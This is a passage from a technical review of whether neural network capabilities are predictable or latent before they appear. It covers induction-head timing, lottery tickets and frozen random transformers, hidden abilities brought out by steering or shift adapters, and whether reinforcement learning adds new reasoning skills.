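tokens of training. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 training steps. Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by about 55% but reduces the number of steps by 23%. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

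Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to when a head began to show the induction pattern, and three seeds at each of six settings gave similar results. Baherwani and colleagues found wide differences between seeds and earlier success in larger models, but they recorded when the whole model first gave the right answer to one particular text. A model may need much more training after its induction heads form before those heads determine its answer.

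The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show how much the timing of the heads themselves varies. Howe examined five Pythia training runs and found that all of them acquired induction heads between the same two checkpoints, at about 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens.

### Forecasts from the first half of the circuit

To measure these differences, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and tested them often. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used a previous-token head score above 0.10 as an early sign of induction. The score passed this threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The loss on training text gave the same order, but only about 50 steps ahead.

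To see how often the alarm would be false, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction because they had only one layer or their training text contained no repetition. Before running further tests, Howe fixed the forecasting rule that induction should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | Forecasts that were right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
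| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Halving the learning rate, however, more than doubled the delay. Howe then found that, across 80 runs, induction typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the early sign, and proposed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times. All five runs at a new learning rate fell within that range. But the range is wide. If the early sign appears at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which covers most of the variation among the original 30 runs. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing training settings than for distinguishing runs that differ only in their seed.

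Dong used the same early sign in public models. In five Pythia models, induction appeared at about 1.24 times the point in training at which the previous-token head formed. Using this ratio, Dong predicted when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. Predictions from randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%. However, five of the six test models differed from the original ones only in that duplicates had been removed from their training text, and Howe's results suggest that predicting the same point in training for every Pythia model might have worked nearly as well. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, is a more independent test and gave almost exactly the same ratio. But Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, so the close match depends on estimating what happened between them.

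These forecasts contradict Lavie and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues less than Dong suggests by presenting them as a direct counterexample to both. Lavie and colleagues say that the previous-token head forms without warning. Howe and Dong wait for that head to form and then forecast the induction head, so they leave the formation of the previous-token head unpredicted. Timing can also depend on the seed, as Baherwani and colleagues found, and still be predictable from what is happening inside a particular run.

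The forecasts undermine the broader idea that sudden abilities can't be anticipated. But so far they cover only one ability, and the tests with many seeds used only small networks and artificial languages. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known early sign.

### When half the circuit is present

The same experiments show that one part of the circuit achieves little by itself. Howe found that OLMo-2, after a billion tokens of training, had a clear previous-token head but predicted repeated text no better than new text. If each component held a share of the ability, as claim (d) says, the model should have predicted repeated text at least slightly better by then.

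A previous-token head also doesn't guarantee that induction will follow. Howe designed a second artificial language in which knowing the previous word helped to predict the next one even without repetition. In ten runs that could not learn induction, the previous-token head still formed, so using it as a warning of induction gave a false alarm every time. Howe avoided these false alarms by also requiring a small improvement on repeated text. The head had a different use in these ten runs and never became part of an induction circuit, which weakens the case for looking back at a successful run and calling its previous-token head a latent form of induction.

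Dong tested whether heads each hold a share of an ability by removing heads from Pythia models soon after the models acquired various abilities. In 32 cases where at least two heads were necessary, removing one left a median of 17% of the ability. If the necessary heads had held equal shares, between 50% and 83% would have remained. Removing a random other head made no difference. However, Dong counted a head as necessary only if removing it destroyed the ability, which weakens the comparison because this selection partly guaranteed large losses.

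However, in the final checkpoints of the larger models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, removing any single head did not change accuracy on the copying task, which stayed at 95%. Removing a particular group of three heads destroyed the ability, and no smaller group did. This suggests that the models had developed spare copies of the necessary heads, rather than spreading the ability thinly across many heads.

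## What untrained networks can already compute

Induction heads and the rotation method for modular addition both form during training, which is evidence against claim (a), that capabilities are present in the random starting weights. A defender of (a) could reply that the ability may exist in some part of the untrained network, or may appear if the network receives its inputs in a suitable form. Researchers have tested both possibilities and found untrained networks more useful than one might expect.

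### Winning tickets

Pruning means deleting weights by setting them to zero. Developers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but networks that start out with so few connections are usually hard to train. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small networks that train well, using this procedure:

1. Save a copy of the random starting weights.
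2. Train the whole network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train them again.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated this pruning over several rounds. In networks that recognise small images, the surviving subnetworks, or "winning tickets", matched the full network's accuracy with 10–20% of its weights or fewer. In a network for handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. The starting values mattered as well as the connections. When the same connections were given new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's once about 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets.

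This only weakly supports (a). A winning ticket still needs training before it can recognise anything, so its starting weights give it only a head start, much as some frequencies have a head start in modular addition. Finding the ticket also required training the full network first.

### Subnetworks that work with random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, went further and never changed the weights at all. They gave each weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer and trained only the scores. For the weight $w_{uv}$ that connects neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the score changes by

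$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $I_v$ the total input to $v$, $Z_u$ the output of $u$, and $\alpha$ the step size. A weight's score rises when its contribution pushes $v$'s input in the direction that lowers the loss.

"What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" describes a subnetwork found inside a Wide ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with 69 million random weights. The subnetwork kept 30% of those weights at their random values and correctly classified 73.3% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights, gets the same score, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 gets 78.1%.

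Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks should exist. Suppose a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, and there are $S$ subnetworks. The chance that none is good enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Even 40 weights have about 138 billion subnetworks that keep exactly half of them, so if one in a billion were good enough, we would expect 138 good ones. (Subnetworks overlap, so the formula is only a guide.) On a smaller image task, accuracy was best when the researchers kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, which is where the number of possible subnetworks is largest. With nearly all the weights in place, the outputs were close to random.

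Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. With high probability, a sufficiently wide block of random attention heads contains a subnetwork that approximates any chosen attention block with the same input size. This generality makes the theorem powerful but weakens its support for (a), because the same random block contains good approximations to both useful and useless blocks.

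### How much information the selection adds

Ramanujan and colleagues do not make the following argument, which is a piece of reasoning and not an experimental result. Suppose we keep half of one million random weights. Specifying which half takes

$$\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} \approx 999{,}990 \text{ bits}$$

or almost one bit per weight. We have therefore made nearly as many yes-or-no choices as there are weights, and we made them by looking at the training data. For Wide ResNet-50, choosing 30% of 69 million weights takes up to 61 million bits, about three for every weight kept. The capability that we credit to the random network may come largely from the selection.

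A page of random letters is similar. If the page is long enough, we can produce any sentence we like by crossing out letters. A sentence of 100 letters takes about 2,600 random ones. But we have to know the sentence to decide which letters to cross out, and we wouldn't say that the page already contained it in any interesting sense.

The figure of one million bits is an upper limit, because many selections may work equally well. If a fraction $q$ of them work, specifying a working one takes only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. If half of all subnetworks could classify photographs, the selection would supply only one bit and (a) would be nearly right. However, the argument that good subnetworks exist assumes that $q$ is extremely small.

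Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, developed a related argument formally. They treat a mask, the list of which weights to keep, as extra parameters to the extent that it depends on the data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx I(m;D) + \mathbb{E}[\text{number of weights kept}]$$

where $I(m;D)$ is the information that the mask $m$ shares with the training data $D$. Their theorem is about how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, so it doesn't measure capabilities directly. But it offers an explanation of why winning tickets exist and yet are so hard to find. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which popular methods for pruning a network before training barely did better than deleting weights at random. Those methods produce masks that contain little information from the data.

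Selecting among random weights becomes more like ordinary training as the number of options grows. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has several fixed random values, and the learning procedure picks one of them. With eight options per connection, a six-layer network did better on an image task than the same network with conventionally trained weights. Choosing among eight values supplies up to three bits of information per connection. With thousands of options, the procedure would amount to training the weights and rounding them.

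### Training only the embeddings

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest to supporting (a). Zhong and Andreas froze the attention heads and MLPs of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer.

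The four tasks were addition modulo 199, retrieving the value paired with a marker earlier in a sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers written backwards, and judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs. Width is the length of the vectors passing through the network.

| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Frozen, width 1,024, only unembedding trained |
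|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The wide networks did not memorise the answers. The ten-digit task has about $8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs of numbers, and training adjusted about 104,000 parameters while 25.2 million stayed frozen. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas tested the networks on pairs left out of training.

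Training only the unembedding is like reading answers off the untrained network's activations. On modular addition, this gave 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs but 0.4% on the test pairs, about the same as guessing (0.5%). So when the inputs were random vectors, a simple readout of the untrained network's activations could not recover the sum of unseen pairs. Training only the embeddings also failed on modular addition, with 1.2% accuracy, but reached 100% on the other three tasks.

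### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to what they call subspace selection. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. A wide random layer computes something different in each subspace, and in a few of them it may compute what a task requires. The trained embeddings steer the activations into such a subspace, and the trained unembedding converts the result into an answer.

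One possible explanation is that the frozen network does its computation along a few directions in its activations. In modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 64% of the variation in its activations after the first layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%, so the activity was spread across many neurons, unlike in a pruned subnetwork. The retrieval task supports this explanation less well, since the ten main directions accounted for 30% of the variation in the frozen network and 84% in the trained one.

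In another test, the embeddings of wide random transformers were trained to imitate narrower random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. Random layers may therefore be useful only for computations that need few dimensions.

On the retrieval task, the frozen heads developed attention patterns similar to those of an induction circuit. In the sequence a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, a first-layer head attended from each value to the marker before it, and a second-layer head attended from the final "b" to "2". This is possible with frozen weights because a head's queries and keys also depend on the vectors it receives, so changing the embeddings changes which positions match.

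Networks with frozen inner layers were much worse at tasks that require a lot of stored information. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers to memorise random associations. The fully trained ones stored 2.88 bits per trainable parameter, and the frozen ones stored 0.41. On simple children's stories, a frozen network of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models, which is roughly like choosing among 14 equally likely tokens rather than 4. The frozen network had about the same loss as a fully trained network of width 32, and it wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together.

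### Whether the ability was already there

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training and become available through "appropriately structured inputs". Their evidence is better than that from pruning, because training changed less than half a percent of the parameters in the ten-digit network, and the frozen layers had to handle sums that were not in its training data.

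But the information count doesn't settle the question, because a short computer program can add ten-digit numbers, so 104,000 trained parameters could easily hold a large part of the method. After training, the embeddings for modular addition placed the numbers on circles, as in fully trained networks, which suggests that the trained parameters do hold part of it. In the rotation method, the layers between the embeddings and the output weights then mainly need to multiply. Training probably supplied the first and last steps, while the random layers supplied a mixture of products, and the output weights picked out the useful ones. If so, the frozen layers contained products useful for modular addition, but not the ability to add.

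The failure at width 16 is consistent with this, since a wider random layer offers more combinations to choose from. But a wider network also has more trained parameters in its embeddings, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) argues that training does not make language models able to compute more. Lewandowski and colleagues start from a universal machine, one that can carry out any algorithm given the right program, and express it as 1,857 rules for replacing pairs of symbols. They then train a codebook that translates the machine's 249 symbols into inputs for a frozen random network and translates the network's outputs back. Above a certain size, random networks of several designs followed every rule. They conclude that training makes language models easier to program,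 because people can use ordinary language instead of a specially trained codebook.

This result shows what random networks can be part of, but it is weak evidence that they have any particular capability. The codebook was trained on all 1,857 rules, so no unseen rules were left for testing the network. The universality also depends on a procedure outside the network that stores its outputs and feeds them back in. And a universal machine can add only when someone gives it a program for adding. If being programmable counted as having a capability, every computer would already have every capability that software could give it.

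Another theorem shows how much an input can supply. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the question. Hsu and Lai calculate these vectors from $n$ examples of the function, with inputs $x_i$ and values $y_i$, so that the network's answer for a new input $x$ is close to

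$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

This is an average of the example values that gives more weight to nearby examples, with $h$ setting how near they must be. The network provides a general method of averaging, which it applies to the function values given in the prompt. The same random weights work for every function in the class, so saying that the network already had one of these functions tells us very little.

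The same problem arises with the complex mappings mentioned earlier, which can match even a random network to an algorithm researchers choose. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports perfect matches with untrained language models that could not do the task, but the mapping needed became simpler as training went on. Since some mapping nearly always exists, a more useful test of (a) would measure how complex the mapping has to be.

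### Deeper networks and later tests

Later experiments confirm that random layers can be useful, but only in shallow networks and on simple tasks. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, repeated the ten-digit addition test at different depths. With frozen random layers, accuracy was 100% at two layers but fell to 23.5% at eight and 22.9% at sixteen. They attribute the drop to rank collapse, in which repeated random processing makes the vectors for different tokens increasingly alike. They suggest that rank collapse also explains why random transformers operate in small subspaces.

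Dong and colleagues froze the query and key weights at their random initial values and trained everything else. These networks formed induction heads and scored 97% on retrieval, compared with 100% for ordinary transformers. When the researchers instead fixed the attention patterns at random, so that they no longer depended on the input, accuracy fell to 11%. Random query and key weights can therefore support an induction circuit if training can adjust their inputs. The heads formed during training, which suggests that the transformer's design makes such circuits easy to learn but doesn't show that they exist before training.

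*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports a less favourable test with six frozen random layers. When the task was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule, the training loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps. The random network made some progress on copying and addition, but did worse on both than a network built around six frozen layers from Gemma, a trained language model. It also did worse than an older type of network of similar size.

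Untrained language models are much less impressive without trained embeddings or a codebook. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. One model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens ranked the same token first for 10.2% of the sequences. The same design favoured a different token when its starting weights were generated from another random seed. These preferences are arbitrary biases rather than skills, but traces of them last through training, and Li and colleagues can use them to identify which random starting weights a model came from.

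*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method that found readable features in three trained language models but no coherent ones in versions of the same models with random weights.

Even a little training can add structure that random weights lack. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks that learned new tasks more easily after training on simple artificial data. To test whether the benefit came only from the size of the weights, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. This removed much of the benefit on retrieval and addition.

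## Abilities a trained network holds before it shows them

Claim (c) is that a trained model can have a capability that appears only with a suitable prompt or intervention. Modular addition gave some support for this, because filtering the network's outputs revealed the rotation method before ordinary test scores did. But the researchers could build that filter only after studying the finished network. An intervention that is simple, works on new inputs and fails on earlier checkpoints would be better evidence.

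### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They asked the models for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. They plotted each model's progress as a path through a "concept space" with one axis for each property, in this case how often the model got the colour right and how often it got the size right.

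How fast a model learned a property depended on what they call its concept signal:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $z$ lists the properties of a picture, $z_i$ is one of them, and $G$ is the process that turns the list into pixels. The signal is strong if changing the property changes the pixels a lot. The models learned colour in fewer steps when the researchers increased the contrast between red and blue, and they learned size in fewer steps when the difference in size was larger. When one signal was much stronger than the other, a model that was asked for a small blue circle early in training drew something close to one of its training classes, with one property right and the other wrong. Later in training, its output turned sharply toward the right combination.

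Park and colleagues suspected that, from the moment of the turn, the model could already vary colour and size separately, although it still drew the wrong picture. To bring out this ability at checkpoints from five runs, they either strengthened the part of the model's internal request vector that stood for "blue" or asked for a more intense blue than usual, which they call overprompting. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in others.

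Pushing the model toward blue did not produce blue pictures before step 6,000, so the push alone can't explain the blue pictures it produced later. In another test, the researchers took the module that processes the request from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, this swap made those prompts work from about the same step at which the other interventions began to work. So after step 6,000, the model mostly had to learn how to interpret the request.

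The gap between having an ability and showing it can last much longer. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model failed to produce pictures of women wearing hats on request even after two million training steps. Researchers could get such pictures from around step 500,000 by changing the model's internal values.

The rotation circuit in modular addition formed gradually, but here the ability appeared suddenly, even when the interventions were used. A network can therefore gain an ability suddenly during training, and that ability can then stay hidden. Park and colleagues suggest that this applies to generative models in general, though most of their evidence comes from tiny synthetic images.

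### One push for every input

Gröger and colleagues looked for hidden capabilities in language models by examining what fine-tuning changes. For an input $x$, they subtracted the activations of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and split the difference in two:

$$h_\ell^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F}_\ell + \tilde{F}_\ell(x)$$

The shared component $\bar{F}_\ell$ is the average difference over all inputs at layer $\ell$, and the input-specific component $\tilde{F}_\ell(x)$ is the remainder. If fine-tuning only switches on an ability the model already has, the shared component should be enough to switch it on.

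They tested 18 language models on 26 benchmarks, 17 for knowledge and reasoning and 9 for behaviours such as answering in a particular language. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. When they kept only the shared part of what LoRA added, the models retained 85% of their improvement on the 17 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. When they removed the shared part instead, the models retained 61%. These figures add up to more than 100% because much of the same improvement can come from either part alone, so the 85% doesn't mean that the input-specific part contributed only 15%.

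A more direct test was to train only the shared part. The "shift adapter" does this by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the activations at every position, whatever the input.

| Method | Mean accuracy, 17 tasks | Numbers trained in a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.620 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 | 40,000 |
| LoRA | 0.745 | 9.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 | All weights |

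The original model still has to work out each answer. But 40,000 numbers at 16 bits each take up about 80 kilobytes, which is plenty of room for new information. Two of the behaviours, the letter cipher mentioned earlier and an equally arbitrary table of word pairs, show that an adapter can use this room. The shared part of LoRA retained 74% of the improvement on these two, the lowest figure for any group of benchmarks. Yet a shift adapter trained on them did as well as LoRA, so its constant vectors must have stored the arbitrary rules.

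So even if a constant push works, that doesn't prove the knowledge was already there. Gröger and colleagues count a capacity as already present only if the push works on inputs the adapter never saw in training. This test rules out a memorised table of words, but perhaps not a memorised cipher, since new words use the same letters.

Their results on timing are more convincing. They trained shift adapters at 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a public model. After 9 billion tokens of training, the adapter already raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On harder tasks, such as science and expert questions, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. The adapter had the same capacity at every checkpoint, so if it had been supplying the scientific knowledge itself, it should have helped earlier. These abilities therefore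 formed during training, at different times for different tasks, and a constant shift could bring them out from then on.

### Reading out who did what to whom

Probing tests for hidden information without requiring the model to produce an answer in words. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* uses probing to study semantic roles, such as who performed an action and when. The researchers trained four small language models on Wikipedia articles, then gave them a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?" The models had to mark the words that answered the question.

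The researchers compared three conditions. In the first two, they froze the layers, which were random in one condition and pretrained in the other, and trained only the word embeddings and a simple readout. In the third, they fine-tuned the whole pretrained model. The scores are the percentage overlap between the marked words and the right ones.

| Parameters in the layers | Random layers, frozen | Pretrained layers, frozen | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Share available without full fine-tuning |
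|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The last column is

$$E = \frac{\text{frozen} - \text{random}}{\text{full} - \text{random}}$$

The random layers are an important control because an untrained network can do surprisingly well with trained embeddings. Pretrained layers scored 12 to 19 points higher than the random ones, so pretraining had put information about roles into them.

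The share in the last column falls as the models grow, even though the frozen scores rise, because fine-tuning adds more in larger models. It isn't clear whether fine-tuning taught the ability behind that extra improvement, or whether the ability was already latent and the simple readout couldn't reach it. Fine-tuning all the weights of an untrained network would have helped to separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it.

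To test whether the models relied on particular neurons, the researchers disabled those that seemed to respond to the person performing an action, then fine-tuned the models. The score for that role fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, but two public model families showed a similar pattern, with disabling the neurons harming smaller models and doing little or no harm to larger ones.

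### Random changes that help

A simpler way to look for hidden abilities is to change the weights at random. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density of a model as the probability that a small random change improves its score on a task by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the score, and $\varepsilon$ for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In the Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compare finding a useful change in a small model to looking for a needle in a haystack, and they describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of such changes.

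Most of these changes produced specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, a change that helped with one task often hurt others. This is some evidence against the idea that the original weights were just slightly off and almost any adjustment would improve performance across tasks.

They also turned random guessing into a training method. It tries thousands of random changes to a trained network's weights, keeps the 50 best and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. On many tasks, this matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of training computation. But when the method started from untrained weights, its performance stayed near zero at every model size.

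The selection argument from the section on untrained networks also applies here, but this time it favours claim (c). Choosing one change out of 3,000 supplies fewer than 12 bits of information about the task, and choosing 50 supplies about 360. Picking the useful subnetwork out of the random image-recognition network took up to 61 million bits. Since the noise contains no information about the task, all of it has to come from the selection, and a few hundred bits can't have taught the model much mathematics.

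However, the abilities they brought out were often modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 86.7%. About 60% of the gain (19.0 percentage points) came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong, and some of these points were probably due to voting, which also improves models trained by other methods.

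Gröger and colleagues suggest that a random change helps when it happens to move the model into a state that a shift adapter could also reach. To test this, they measured how far they could rescale or rotate a trained shift before it lost half its benefit. Random search found no useful changes in the quarter of cases where the shift tolerated the least alteration, but succeeded in 17% of the quarter where it tolerated the most. This fits their explanation, although most searches failed even in the most tolerant quarter.

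### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This can raise scores a lot, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

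Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably look incapable if tested once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, during training on 2,000 competition problems.

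| Training steps | New problems solved, 1 attempt | New problems solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better on the first attempt, but the original solved more problems when given enough attempts. The same reversal occurred with other models, and in programming and visual reasoning. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original also solved.

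AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could guess one by luck over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the programming results, because guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. Picking the right attempt out of 256 takes only 8 bits of information, which is too little for the checker to have supplied the solution.

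They also claim that all of the trained model's lines of reasoning were already in the original. The evidence for this is weaker. They showed that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but for only two problems with 16 solutions each.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out which tokens accounted for the gain, they had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

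Because the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, even that small share meant the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each, and it could choose them to suit the problem. Another result doesn't have this weakness. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the original model to begin with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. A word that is the same for every problem can't contain the answers, so the original model must already have had the ability behind that part of the improvement.

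Zhang and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the "revealing" view, that reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely solutions even more likely. They tried to produce this effect by sampling more heavily from the solutions to which the original model gave high probability, but this brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems.

### When the parts are there but the solution is not

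*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the standard reinforcement learning method gets no useful signal from problems on which a model's every attempt fails, even though these may be the ones that require new reasoning. But the model might already have the separate skills needed to solve them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can then combine those skills into lines of reasoning that the original model lacked. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that this happens only if earlier training has taught the model the separate skills.

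Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small language models both operations separately, gave some of them examples of the two combined, and then used reinforcement learning on combined problems. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

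| Combined examples before reinforcement learning | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Without combined examples, the model performed each operation almost perfectly on its own but never solved a combined problem, and reinforcement learning didn't help. After 100 combined examples, it could solve some, and reinforcement learning then raised its score even when it was allowed 64 attempts at each problem. The model could now solve problems it had failed 64 times before reinforcement learning, which differs from what Yue and colleagues found.

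Gemma-3-1B, another small model, also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt score to 47.6%. It seemed to be an exception until Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Those few successes were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the model.

Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning adds an ability depends on what the model can already do, and this seems right. The models that Yue and colleagues studied could already solve most of the problems occasionally, so training mainly made them more reliable. By contrast, a model that has two skills but can't combine them gains a new ability when it learns to do so.

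*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training models on separate skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably improve performance on tasks that combined them. The models also needed to practise the combined tasks.

Gemma's rare successes show that it can be unclear whether a model has an ability. If a model fails 9,600 attempts, its average success rate is probably below about 1 in 3,000, but it may not be zero. Whether such a model "has" the ability depends on how many attempts we count as a fair test.

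### "Latent" and "easy to learn next"

Claim (c) is too easy to satisfy if any ability that a model can pick up quickly counts as latent. Gröger and colleagues found a case where quick learning and latent ability differ. They trained OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, using either LoRA or a shift adapter, which only adds a constant shift. At the checkpoint with 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA taught the model 40 to 42 of the scripts, but the shift adapter produced only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter produced 38 to 41. Most scripts were therefore easy to learn at the earlier checkpoint, but a constant shift could produce them only at the later one. LoRA alone would have shown almost no difference between the two checkpoints.

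It may be better to treat latency as a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone must add to a model. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define $C(T_\delta)$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. The information that the model already contains about the task is

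$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

On this measure, an ability is strongly latent if the task is complicated but the program needed to bring it out is short. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained could reach high scores in mathematics, translation and following instructions, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers trained them further, the models reached the same scores with much shorter programs.

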